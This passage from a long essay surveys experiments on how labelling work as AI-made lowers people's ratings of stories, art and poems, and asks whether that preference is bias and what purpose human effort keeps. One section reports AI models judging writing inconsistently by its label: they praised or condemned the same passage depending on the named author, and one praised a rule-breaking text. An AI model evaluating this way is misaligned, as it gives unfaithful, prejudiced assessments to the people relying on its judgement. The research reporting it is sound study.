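| The label credited a person who had used AI | About as large as for AI alone |

In the last row, for the prize-winning stories, the label lowered scores by 0.393 points when it named AI alone and by 0.390 when it named a person using AI. Readers seem to have treated any AI involvement as machine authorship.

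But the label did not tell them how much the person had done. The novelist with the ferry could explain which parts of the book were her own work, and this might make a difference. In FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, researchers who ran a separate study say the degree of AI involvement probably matters, though they did not vary it either.

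Disclosing AI use can also affect how people see the maker. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI. If a writer discloses using a chatbot, readers may therefore trust the writer less as well as enjoy the work less.

### Effort and authenticity

One explanation is that people value work they think took effort. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* connects this with the "handmade effect", the tendency to value handcrafted goods above equivalent factory-made ones. AI labels do change beliefs about effort. Todasco and Cesare's readers estimated that the same story took 148 minutes to write when the label named a person, and 6 minutes when it named Claude.

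Readers who thought a story had taken longer to write tended to enjoy it more, even among those who knew that Claude had written it. But they may have guessed a longer time because they enjoyed the story. If perceived effort were the main cause of enjoyment, enjoyment should have dropped substantially when the AI label cut the estimate from 148 minutes to 6, and it didn't. Either perceived effort matters less than the correlation suggests, or the AI label had some advantage, such as novelty, that made up for the loss.

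Raj, Berg and Seamans favour perceived authenticity as the explanation. They measured it in eight experiments and reasoned in three steps:

1. The AI label made readers find the writing less authentic.
2. Readers who found it more authentic gave it higher ratings.
3. When the analysis compared readers who found the writing equally authentic, the label made almost no difference.

According to *The authenticity penalty*, the label lowered ratings by 0.327 points overall, and 0.292 of that went together with lower authenticity.

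The first step, from label to perceived authenticity, is secure because the researchers assigned labels at random. The step from authenticity to liking is less certain because authenticity was not randomly assigned, and readers who disliked a story for some other reason may have called it inauthentic afterwards. Many people may also use "authentic" partly to mean that a person made the work, in which case the explanation comes close to restating the effect. Perceived effort and how meaningful readers found the story could also explain the label effect, since in several of the experiments it disappeared when the analysis controlled for either one.

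A third explanation is that AI art threatens people's belief that humans are special. In four experiments with 1,708 people, reported in *Defending humankind*, participants found the same artwork less creative and felt less awe when it had an AI label. *Beauty Is Human* reports that the effect was strongest among people who think only humans can be creative. For stories, however, Raj, Berg and Seamans twice measured whether readers felt AI threatened their identity, and this did not explain the lower ratings.

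Todasco and Cesare recommend experiments that vary effort directly. Researchers could tell some readers that Shen Yang's science-fiction story came from a single request and others that it took 66 rounds of prompting. If the second group liked it more, perceived effort would have to be part of the reason.

### What AI labels do to pictures

De Rooij (2025) combined the results of many experiments on pictures in a meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, and sorted their measures into three groups.

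| What people judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Average label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, form and other visible features | 6 | 16 | Negative, small |
| Emotion, beauty and liking | 27 | 94 | Negative, small |
| Meaning, creativity and skill | 26 | 49 | Negative, moderate |

The pattern fits fairly well with Dutton's distinction between enjoying a work and admiring what its maker did. People still find pictures with an AI label fairly attractive, but they think less of the skill and meaning behind them.

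Dutton's view does not explain why an AI label would make a picture's colour look worse. Goodman might say that people look at a picture differently once they know its origin. A more mundane explanation is that people who think less of a picture rate it lower on everything. Six studies are too few to decide between these explanations.

The effect also varied a good deal from study to study. It was weaker among younger people (Dolan 2026, *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers*) and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. The AI label lowered ratings of meaning less for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract ones, but it lowered ratings of emotion more.

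De Rooij interprets the difference by age as a sign that attitudes may be changing between generations. But people may also grow more suspicious of AI art as they get older, and only studies that follow the same people for years could separate the two explanations. The evidence on age is mixed. Bellaiche and colleagues found no relation between age and the label effect in their first experiment, and Raj, Berg and Seamans found no consistent differences by age, sex or familiarity with AI.

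De Rooij also warns that many experiments describe the AI as an independent artist, though artists more often use it as a material. Researchers at Columbia University, for example, told participants that a painting came from a program "which imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord". That poorly describes how Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and it may provoke a stronger reaction than an accurate description.

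### Human pictures beside AI pictures

The same Columbia researchers ran six experiments with 2,965 people, starting in 2017. In the first, 119 people each saw pictures with both labels and rated those with the AI label lower on every measure, including colour. In the second, 415 people each saw pictures under only one condition. The AI label still lowered their estimates of skill and price, but no longer reliably affected how colourful or complex the pictures seemed. Some of the effect on visible features may therefore depend on asking people to compare humans with machines.

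Three of the later experiments tested whether AI art changes opinions of human art. People saw two paintings in sequence. In the relevant comparison, the second painting always had a human label, while the first had either an AI label or a human one. People rated the same second painting more highly when the first had an AI label. In two of the experiments, they specifically judged it more creative.

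This is the most direct evidence so far on whether machine authorship makes human work seem worse, and it suggests the opposite. But participants spent only a few minutes with two clearly labelled pictures, so it cannot show whether years of seeing mostly unlabelled AI images would make polished human pictures look ordinary, as Walton's theory suggests they might.

In the last experiment, 527 people saw a painting attributed to a fictional artist, Avery Taylor, working with an AI program. On average they valued it less than a painting by a person alone but more than one by AI alone. They credited Taylor with 54 per cent of the work if they had just seen an AI painting, but only 37 per cent if they had just seen a human one. Opinions about how much a maker contributed can evidently change a great deal without any change in the facts about the work.

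Raj, Berg and Seamans found no such middle position for stories. This may be because the paintings' label named an artist, while the stories' label mentioned only a participant in an earlier study, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The AI label also cut estimates of a painting's price by 62 per cent in the last Columbia experiment. Such estimates may not predict how people spend their own money, because Abel found that readers were willing to pay as much to finish a story whether it was labelled as written by AI or by a human.

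### True labels, false labels and AI judges

Most of these experiments put both the human and AI labels on works with the same real origin. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, compared human and AI writing and also switched the labels. They used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in the same 30 styles. For each pair, 556 people and 13 AI models chose the passage that better fitted the style.

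| What the judges saw | People chose the AI passage | AI judges chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI passages. True labels removed that preference, and reversed labels increased it. People chose the AI passages 13.7 percentage points more often with reversed labels than with true ones, a difference of about one choice in seven.

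Some of this effect may come from respect for a famous writer, since the human label named Queneau and his translator, while the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with a label that credited "an award-winning AI". The results were similar, but only AI models took part in these repeats. The experiment therefore cannot separate people's preference for human writing from a preference for Queneau.

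The AI judges moved by 34.3 points, two and a half times as far as people did. For the exercise in Cockney, a London dialect, they chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39 with true labels and 35 times out of 39 with reversed ones. In their explanations, they praised Wright's phonetic spelling for its commitment to the accent when the labels were true. When the same spelling appeared under GPT-4's name, one model called it "nearly incomprehensible" and another called it "caricatured".

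In a second study, 14 AI models judged passages written by themselves and by one another, and explained their choices. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one model explained its choice between the same two passages, first with true labels and then with the labels reversed. The model changed its choice in 32.5 per cent of pairs. Arguments about clarity switched to favouring the other passage in only 9 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for arguments about whether a passage obeyed the rules of its style. The models explained their choices afterwards, so these arguments may not have led to the choices.

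Haverals and Martin think the models learned the preference from human writing and from the human ratings used in their training. If so, the AI judges' preference is not independent evidence that human work is better. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But anyone who uses AI to help judge a writing contest would be wise not to tell it who or what wrote each entry.

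### Moral objections

People may also give AI work low ratings because they disapprove of how it was made. In the Scientific American article *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology of art at ETH Zurich, describes three experiments with 100 people each. In the first, people saw AI pictures in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of them also read a short text explaining that the system had learned from a large collection of artworks paired with descriptions that included artists' names.

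Those who read the text thought it less acceptable to make such pictures with AI, especially for money or acclaim, but found the pictures just as attractive. In the second experiment, hearing that some of the works had sold or won praise did not make informed participants any more accepting. The third tested for automatic reactions with a fast sorting task, and participants showed no strong tendency to associate AI art with "bad" or human art with "good". Bara concludes that people learn their moral resistance to AI art over time.

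With only 50 people in each group, the first experiment could easily have missed an effect on attractiveness as small as those in the label studies. But it does show that moral disapproval can grow without a comparable fall in how much people like the pictures. Most label experiments do not measure disapproval and liking separately. Researchers could separate them by comparing an ordinary AI label with one saying the system was trained only on work by artists who had agreed and been paid. Any loss of value that remained under the second label would be harder to attribute to the treatment of artists.

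### Scientific writing and proofs

Few experiments have tested AI labels on scientific work, and most of those concern writing about research. *LLM or Human?* varied whether readers of research abstracts were told that a chatbot had been involved. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), when told, readers rated abstracts written entirely by a chatbot lowest for quality and trust, and abstracts written by a person and edited by a chatbot highest for clarity. Because these abstracts differed in wording as well as in label, the comparison does not isolate the label's effect.

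Other studies found little reaction to AI authorship. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts, and some knew that AI had written the original. Those who knew were slightly less confident in the text. Reviewers later accepted 77 per cent of the AI-written abstracts edited by researchers who knew their origin, and 71 per cent of those edited by researchers who did not. Both differences could have been due to chance. In *Man vs. machine*, which tested research blog posts in eleven countries, learning that AI had written a text did not make readers distrust it.

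People may mind AI authorship less when they read mainly for information. A busy researcher, for instance, may not care whether a person or an AI summarised a paper. It is too early to be confident, because the studies used different texts, readers and questions.

Experiments that put different labels on the same proof or discovery are even harder to find. Mathematicians have complained about AI proofs, but they may be objecting to the proofs themselves rather than the label. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. In the earlier results they cited, the AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs. To measure the label's effect, researchers would have to give specialists the same short proof, tell half of them that AI wrote it, and ask them all how elegant and illuminating they found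 it.

One of Queneau's exercises, which bans the letter "e", suggests what such an experiment might find. GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people still chose it. With reversed labels, only 6 of 33 did, even though it was now labeled as human. The numbers are small, but a human label apparently did little to help a text with an obvious fault. AI judges were more lenient, and one of them praised the faulty version for leaving out the letter. If mathematicians are like the human readers, a label should have little effect on whether they accept a proof they have checked, though it could still affect how beautiful they think it is.

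## Whether the preference for human work is a bias or a sound judgement

If mathematicians find a proof less beautiful after learning that AI wrote it, they may be prejudiced, or they may have learned something that matters. Audition judges who lower a violinist's marks on discovering that she is a woman are prejudiced, since her playing sounded the same before they knew. But race officials are not prejudiced if they take back a marathon medal after discovering that the winner rode a bus for six miles, even though the discovery doesn't change how the winner crossed the finish line.

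People who rate a picture lower when it is labelled as AI-made may be like the audition judges, because the picture has not changed. They may instead be like the race officials, because they are partly judging what somebody did, as Dutton thought people should, and have just learned that no person made the picture.

### A test of relevance

Rating a work lower because it is labelled as AI-made may be reasonable if the work's origin is relevant to the quality people are rating, but it is a mistake if the origin is irrelevant. Marathon officials are right to deny a medal to someone who skipped part of the course, because the medal is for running the whole way. A player's sex, however, has no bearing on how well she plays, so judges who mark her down for being a woman are wrong.

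| Quality | Is origin relevant? | A lower rating under an AI label is |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful | No, anyone can see the colours | A mistake |
| Skilful | Yes, if the word refers to the maker's skill | Reasonable, if the label is true |
| Beautiful | Formalists think not, but on Walton's theory it can be | A mistake or not, depending on the theory |
| Worth a lot of money | Only if it affects what buyers will pay | A forecast about buyers |
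| Enjoyable | Yes, if knowing it affects the person's enjoyment | A report of the person's own experience |

By this test, people make a mistake when they rate an artwork's colour lower because it is labelled as AI-made, though *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* found this effect to be small. The larger drop in ratings of meaning, creativity and skill may be reasonable.

A preference based on a relevant fact can still be a bias if people give that fact too much weight. AI labels rarely specify how much a person contributed, so someone who concludes from one that no human skill went into the work has gone beyond the evidence. People's reasons should also stay the same when the labels are swapped. The AI judges failed this test when they praised a Cockney spelling under one name and called it caricatured under another.

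Creativity is a harder case than colour or skill. In *Synthetic Disenchantment* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Julia Minarik imagines two red canvases that look exactly alike, one by a person and one by an image generator. She argues that calling a work creative is a claim about how its maker produced it, so nobody can judge creativity without some idea of what the maker did. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess, for example, can't tell whether a move is creative. In her view, people admire the maker for choosing to try something because of an inkling that it would be worth finding.

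Minarik allows that AI may sometimes be creative, but gives two reasons for valuing its creativity less. One is that people cannot easily follow or use what a machine does. She knows how she would take the kind of Polaroid that DALL-E imitated for her, down to bending the corner, but she could not make a picture by removing noise from random dots. This reason is weak, since most museum visitors could not cast a bronze either. She also admits that the problem lies with the viewer.

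Her other reason is that people build a culture together and enjoy one another's discoveries, while current AI takes no pleasure in what it finds. This is more persuasive, but it is a reason to care about human work rather than to think it better made. A mother who keeps her son's drawing and throws away a stranger's is not prejudiced, as long as she doesn't claim her son draws better. Some of the preference for human work may be partiality of this kind, which can be reasonable without being a judgement of quality.

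### Copies, coincidences and the artist's hands

In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) used experiments to separate two reasons why people value originals above identical duplicates. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes one of their experiments, in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half heard that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and the rest heard that one artist had seen the other's painting and copied it.

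People who believed the resemblance was a coincidence gave the two paintings similar values. Those who believed one painter had copied the other valued the copy especially low and the original especially high. Everyone had been told that only one of each painting existed, so scarcity does not explain the difference. This result supports the view that people are making a sound judgement, because they objected to the second picture of the bridge only when they believed its painter had taken the composition from somebody else, which is relevant to what the painter achieved.

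In the last experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the sculpture much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if machinery had done most of the work, but the difference was far smaller for the furniture. *The duality of art* (Newman, 2013) adds that the total effort was the same in both versions. Newman and Bloom think people feel that an artist's touch passes something of the artist into the object. Psychologists call this belief "contagion", and it can also make an object less appealing, since people say they would not wear a sweater that Hitler had touched.

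Valuing an object because of who touched it looks more like superstition than valuing a performance does. But the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer defends it, according to *The Vanity of Small Differences* (Liao, Meskin and Fletcher, 2020), and few people would call a family foolish for treasuring a grandmother's ring. Touch cannot explain much of the label effect on stories, though, because readers don't suppose that an author has handled the words on their screen. Similarly, a human illustrator's digital picture is as untouched as one made with Midjourney.

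Newman and Bloom used imaginary cases and asked about money. Liao and colleagues point out that people may have been guessing what collectors would pay instead of judging the art for themselves. Liao's team therefore asked 286 visitors to an exhibition in Leeds to rate the artistic quality of six tapestries by Grayson Perry. Perry had designed the tapestries in Photoshop, and computer-operated looms in Belgium had woven each one in about five hours.

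Visitors who felt more strongly that the tapestries contained Perry's "essence" also rated their quality higher. Liking the tapestries may have produced the feeling, so this does not show that the feeling raised the ratings. Visitors who read about the looms beforehand reported nearly as strong a sense of Perry's essence as those who read about them afterwards, at 4.9 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale. The difference could be due to chance, and the comparison was weak because some visitors turned the pages early and the exhibition also mentioned the looms. Still, the average visitor seems to have sensed Perry's essence in tapestries that a machine wove. If people can have this feeling about a work because an artist designed it, they might also have it about a picture whose maker closely directed an image generator.

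### Favourites and the guesses people make

People online often see unlabelled pictures and have to guess who made them. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in autumn 2024. Readers judged which of 50 pictures were made by a person, when 26 were by AI, and then named their favourite. The typical reader got 60 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

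Of the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had judged its origin, 76.6 per cent thought that a person had made it. Only 54.6 per cent of the other readers thought so about the same pictures. Some people answer "human" more often than others, and some pictures look human to nearly everyone, so the researchers allowed for both:

H = β × F + a + g + error

Here H is 1 if a person judged a picture to be human-made and 0 if not, and F is 1 if the picture was that person's favourite. The term a is the person's general tendency to answer "human", and g is the picture's tendency to get that answer. The estimate of β was 0.221, so people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite.

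The link was almost as strong for AI pictures (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4), and it held for all 50. The figure was 22.6 among the 4,704 readers who had seen none of the pictures before, so people were not just recognising famous paintings they loved.

People may like a picture more because they believe a person made it, which would be the label effect produced by their own belief. Or they may believe a person made it because they find it so moving. The data can't separate these explanations, and people may also have wanted their answers to agree, or sensed an intention in a picture that affected both answers. If they did treat beauty as evidence of a human maker, it was a poor guide, because AI had made 55.6 per cent of the favourites, compared with 52.2 per cent of the other pictures that the same people judged.

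The best evidence of prejudice comes from the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art. Of these readers, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80 per cent of those who did thought that a person had made it. The group identified more pictures correctly than any other opinion group, so they were not careless. But someone who credits the best AI pictures to people will keep concluding that the art they love is human, and may never discover that they like AI pictures.

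Such people are wrong if they think AI pictures always look worse, but they may be right that the pictures have less skill or meaning behind them. Enjoying a picture does not show how much skill went into it, just as Smith's enjoyment of the speeded-up Liszt did not show that anyone had played that fast. The survey asked for opinions of AI art "on an artistic level" and did not separate these two complaints.

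These results come from readers of one blog who chose to take the test, and the organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious defects. People also named their favourite after judging every picture, so they may have picked one they already believed was made by a human.

### Poems without their authors

The same researchers found a similar pattern when people gave their ratings first. They reanalysed a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, in which 696 people rated ten poems. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Dorothea Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of other poets. One group of 230 saw no author's name and guessed each poem's origin after rating it.

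The likelihood that these readers would guess a person had written a poem rose by 11.5 percentage points with each extra point they gave it on a seven-point quality scale. Yet they gave the AI poems 5.30 on average and the human poems 4.18, so a high rating was a sign of AI authorship.

The remaining participants read the poems with labels. Naming a poet as the author, instead of an AI program, raised the rating by 0.81 points. Readers without labels rated poems they believed were written by humans 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were written by AI. The two differences are similar, as one would expect if belief affects liking in the same way with or without a label, but this doesn't prove that it does. The human label also named the poet, so some of the 0.81 points may reflect respect for famous poets.

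If readers prefer AI poems when they see no labels, that shows that labels make them unfair only if ratings without labels are a good measure of a poem's value. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, gives reasons to doubt that they are. About 90 per cent of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most, and Porter and Machery themselves suggest that participants liked the AI poems partly because the poems were easier to understand. Davis, a computer scientist, looked through the 50 poems that ChatGPT had written for the project and found almost no original thoughts or phrases. He thinks the Whitman poem in the set is far better than ChatGPT's cheerful, shallow imitation, but that it may be perfectly reasonable to enjoy the imitation more.

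Davis also recalls an experiment by the critic I. A. Richards, who gave his students thirteen poems without the poets' names. Some students admired bombastic verse by Alfred Noyes, and one felt only disgust at a sonnet by John Donne. Hiding a poet's name protects readers from prejudice, but it also removes a reason to persist with a difficult poem. Someone who sees Eliot's name may read the poem twice and find more in it. They may also pretend to find more, and nobody knows how much rereading and pretence each contributed to the 0.81 points. Newer systems write better than ChatGPT 3.5, so the criticism of its poems may not apply to theirs.

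### What readers pay

*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports a survey in which 72.9 per cent of participants said they would pay extra for human work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested what people do with their own money.

In one experiment, 654 Americans read about the acclaimed author Jason Brown and then started a short story that GPT-4 had written in his style, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half the readers learned that GPT-4 had written it, while the rest believed that Brown had. The story broke off just as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI. Readers stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it.

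The experimenters then drew a price at random. A reader who had offered 20 cents would get the ending for 12 cents if the price was 12, and would go without it if the price was 30. Under this rule, readers do best by offering exactly what the ending is worth to them. If they offer less, they risk missing it at a price they would have paid, and if they offer more, they risk having to pay more than it is worth to them.

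Readers who knew that GPT-4 had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower overall than other readers did. But both groups offered almost exactly the same amount, about 18 cents and 2.3 minutes of work, and spent about as long reading. Even the 36.6 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same with or without the AI label, though they rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it had the label.

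This could mean that the low ratings were mostly insincere. People may feel they ought to disapprove of AI writing, and express disapproval when no money is at stake. But the relevance test predicts much the same result. Someone who offers 18 cents for an ending wants to know what happens to the professor, and the author's identity has little to do with that. The same reader could still sincerely think the story is less of an achievement.

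The individual ratings suggest that the preference is partly a sound judgement and partly a bias. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI label lowered ratings of how authentic the narrator sounded by 0.79 points, and origin is arguably relevant to authenticity. But the label also lowered ratings of how atmospheric the writing was by 0.65 points. The same words should create the same atmosphere whoever wrote them, so general disapproval of AI probably affected readers' answers.

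The experiment used one story and small sums, and it can't rule out a premium for human writing of about 3 cents, a sixth of the average offer. Readers also made their offers halfway through the story, when curiosity is strong. Abel and Johnson note that people might still refuse to start a book with an AI label, or pay more for human writing when others can see them. Of those who said they would pay more, 64 per cent gave the livelihoods of human writers as one of their reasons. That is a reason to support writers, but offering less for the end of a GPT-4 story would not have helped them.

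### From ratings to value

None of these experiments can show by itself whether human work is more valuable. In Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, Newman stresses that a related set of results is about what people think makes originals valuable, not what actually does. How far ratings can answer this question depends on what value is.

Some philosophers think that a work's value depends on how people respond when they understand it properly. In 1757, David Hume made the shared verdict of practised and unprejudiced critics the standard of taste. If he was right, informed people's ratings bear directly on value. Other philosophers think that a work's value doesn't depend on anybody appreciating it, so a sonnet that nobody reads may still be a considerable achievement. Formalists locate a picture's value in its visible features, and Bradford locates the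 value of an achievement partly in the maker's effort. On these views, ratings are only evidence of what people believe.

If value does depend on informed appreciation, it matters which labels were true. GPT-4 wrote the story about the professor, so the readers who saw the AI label knew the truth, and the higher ratings came from readers whom the researchers had misled. People presumably wrote the prize-winning stories that Raj, Berg and Seamans used, so there the higher ratings came from readers who had been told the truth. Compared with a false label, the true one lowered ratings of the AI story and raised ratings of the human stories. This is a stronger argument for the preference than the fact that many people share it.

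Accurate information about who made a work does not settle whether the preference for human work is a bias, because a true fact can also trigger prejudice. The audition judges were right that the violinist was a woman, but judging her by it was still prejudice. Hume required critics to be free of prejudice as well as experienced, and we can't apply that requirement without knowing which facts should affect their verdict. The relevance test is meant to identify those facts, and no number of ratings can replace it.

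Liao and colleagues argue that anyone who calls people's concern with the artist's touch irrational has to explain why it appears in a museum as well as in online studies. This is a fair request, but a common response can still be mistaken. For example, most people are reluctant to wear Hitler's sweater, but their reluctance is not evidence that the sweater is any less warm.

The people in these experiments were not very well informed either. Nobody can learn from a one-line label that Jason Allen spent hours refining his description, or that another picture came from the first thing somebody typed. To appreciate the pictures in an informed way, people would need a full account of how each was made and time to look at both.

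### If the preference fades

Alwin de Rooij, whose meta-analysis found weaker effects among younger people, compares the resistance to AI art with early worries about photography and says it may be "transitional rather than permanent" (*Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, Dolan, 2026). But *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the penalty for AI-written fiction as extremely hard to overcome. Both could be right, because a preference that survives every attempt to remove it in a short experiment may still disappear over a generation. It may also last, as the preference for handmade goods has since factories began making cheaper ones.

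If the preference for human work faded, that would not prove it had been a prejudice, because people can also stop noticing something that matters. Many people came to respect photography as they learned what photographers do, such as waiting for an owl to open its eyes. If viewers came to admire AI artists because they learned how much work some of them put in, their earlier low opinion would have rested partly on ignorance. But if they came to call a picture made from a one-line request as skilful as a painting that took a month, they might be praising skill that nobody had used.

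If nearly every illustrator used AI for something, viewers would learn very little about a picture from an AI label and would be right to ignore it. Minarik suggests that people may one day treat AI systems as members of their community and come to value their creativity. She could still be right to value it less now, because her argument is about current systems, which take no pleasure in what they make.

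Tracking which ratings of AI work recover would help separate bias from sound judgement. If people stopped rating the colours of AI pictures lower but still gave their makers less credit for skill, they would have dropped the part of the preference that was clearly a mistake.

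## Purpose when a machine could do it better

Even if audiences judged human work fairly, people would still have to decide whether to keep making it. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove an inequality about networks. A model could probably prove it by the evening, since a single prompt was enough for most of the results that OpenAI released in October. She decides not to use it and spends four months finding a proof herself.

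On Bradford's, Hurka's and Hirji's theories, she has achieved about as much as she would have in 2015, because her effort, her plans and her use of her abilities are the same. But in 2015 she could have said that nobody would know whether the inequality was true unless somebody did the work. Now a colleague can ask why she doesn't just use the model.

The colleague may agree that her proof will be a fine achievement and still ask what the four months are for. Four months of work is a very slow way to find out whether the inequality is true, and if that is her aim, von Kriegstein would count most of her effort as wasted. If she wants to find the proof herself, there is no quicker way, but it is hard to explain why anyone should want to find a proof that a machine could give them by the evening.

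### Games in a world without need

The philosopher Bernard Suits dealt with a similar question in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue in which he sides with the insect in Aesop's fable that spends the summer playing while the ant stores food. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full definition, which Hurka sets out in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas' *Games and the Good*, has three parts, which apply to doing mathematics as well as to playing golf.

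| Part of the definition | Golf | The unaided proof |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that people can describe without mentioning the game | The ball is in the hole | There is a correct proof of the inequality |
| Rules that forbid the most efficient means | Players may not carry the ball to the hole | She may not ask a model |
| Accepting the rules because they make the activity possible | The golfer wants to play golf | She wants to find the proof herself |

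The third part excludes people who have no choice. Hurka's example is a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. He isn't playing a game, since he would much rather have the machine. The mathematician was in a similar position in 2015, when no machine could have found the proof for her. She may work the same way today, but by Suits's definition she is now playing a game. John Danaher calls such activities "games by default" on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). His examples include building your own house and doing scientific research in a world where machines can do both.

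Suits imagined a world in which people only have to think of a house and machines build it. One of his characters takes up carpentry anyway, because it requires more skill than ordering houses by telepathy. Suits thought that everyone in this world would mainly play games, and concluded that playing games is the highest good.

The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that nobody can picture the games Suits has in mind. Yorke argues that people with endless time would tire of any game with a known best strategy, and eventually even of chess, so Suits has given us nothing definite to hope for. Danaher replies that people could keep moving on to new games, and that a game machines have solved may still be far too hard for people to solve. Mathematics still has plenty of unsolved problems, but a mathematician who wants one has to get to it before someone asks a model to solve it.

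However, Suits's definition does not answer the colleague, because it describes what the mathematician is doing but does not explain why she should do it. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, Suits separates winning, which makes sense only within a game, from the goal of taking part, which is "not, strictly speaking, a part of the game at all".

### Why difficulty could be worth choosing

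Hurka thinks that reaching a difficult goal is good in itself, even if the goal is as trivial as getting a ball into a hole. He offers a rough way to measure this. Each goal that a person reaches without relying on luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal reached as a means to it. Suppose the mathematician proves four small lemmas, uses two of them for each of two larger steps, and combines the two steps to prove the inequality. The lemmas are worth 1 unit each, the larger steps 3 each and the inequality 7:

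4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 7 = 17

Seven unconnected results would be worth only 7 units, and the inequality might be worth a single unit if she had reached it in one step. The numbers are only illustrative, but she can use them to tell the colleague that the model can give her the proof but not the 16 units that come from working her way to it.

Hurka adds a second source of value, which is loving a good thing for what makes it good. A golfer who plays only for money accepts the rules but doesn't care that they make golf hard. An amateur who loves the difficulty has this additional value. Likewise, the mathematician gains more if she works without the model because she loves hard problems than if she does so because her department has banned it.

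Other philosophers put less weight on difficulty. Tasioulas, in his half of his paper with Hurka, holds that the main good in games is play itself. According to Hurka, C. Thi Nguyen emphasises the aesthetic experience of one's own actions, such as the elegance of a good move. *Games and the Good Life* argues that Hurka and Tasioulas are each only partly right. If Tasioulas or Nguyen is closer to the truth, a mathematician who hates every minute of the four months gets much less out of them than 17 units suggests. But the model does not stop her from playing, or from noticing an elegant step in her own argument.

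All these accounts work best for people who already want to play. Robert Waldinger, a psychiatrist who directs a long-running study of adult lives at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that he agonised over the essays he had to write every week at school. At 12 he would have been delighted to stop, but now he is glad that his teachers made him write them. Many people come to love a difficult activity this way, after years of following its rules unwillingly. If machines remove the practical reasons for learning to write or prove things, fewer people may reach the point where they would choose to.

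Hurka also thinks games are less valuable than some of the activities they would replace. He thinks Garry Kasparov deserves less admiration than Nelson Mandela, even if chess at that level is as difficult as politics, because Mandela's goal was worth more and an achievement is better in itself when it brings about something good. In Suits's utopia, people could perform every medical procedure as a game, but they would not be curing anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. Medicine would keep the value it gets from its complexity but lose the value it gets from the patient's recovery.

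The mere existence of a substitute does not have this effect. A surgeon who saves a patient has saved a life even if an equally good colleague was free, and the colleague could spend the time on somebody else. But if a machine could operate more safely at almost no cost, a surgeon who insisted on operating herself would put the patient at risk for the sake of her own achievement. The mathematician endangers nobody by working alone, but the world could easily have had her theorem in March instead of July.

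### Two books about full automation

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks such work is bad for most people, including many who enjoy it. But he fears that automating the rest of life would block human achievement and turn people into passive recipients of benefits. He considers whether people could merge with machines to keep up. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects this because it would make people too dependent on technology and still leave them with a life of work. He prefers a retreat into virtual worlds and games, and writes that "the arc of human history bends towards the utopia of games".

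Welcoming the end of work was easier when machines seemed likely to take the worst jobs first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how exposed different occupations are to automation with how satisfying and meaningful people find them. The most exposed jobs tended to be less satisfying in data from 2013, but not in data from 2023, when the exposed occupations included teaching and therapy. Danaher argues in his book that people should hate even the jobs they enjoy, but a therapist who sees patients getting better may be harder to persuade of this than a warehouse worker.

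In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant, according to Hammerton's (2024) review. In shallow redundancy, nobody needs your labour, but you can still work at getting fit or learning Greek. In deep redundancy, even that effort is unnecessary, because tiny robots exercise your muscles while you sleep and an AI edits your brain so that you know Greek in the morning.

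Bostrom thinks people could still have artificial purposes, which they create by making the permitted means part of the goal, as golfers do. He also expects pleasure and the experience of beauty to make up for much of what people would lose. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh these goods against one another, so nobody can tell whether the gains would outweigh the losses.

### Chosen difficulty and being needed

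If a nurse misses her night shift, sick people go without care, whereas a golfer who misses a Saturday game disappoints a partner at most. Making the rules of golf harder would not make the golfer needed in the way the nurse is. Many people want to be needed in that way, and they may feel that the games Suits offers are no substitute.

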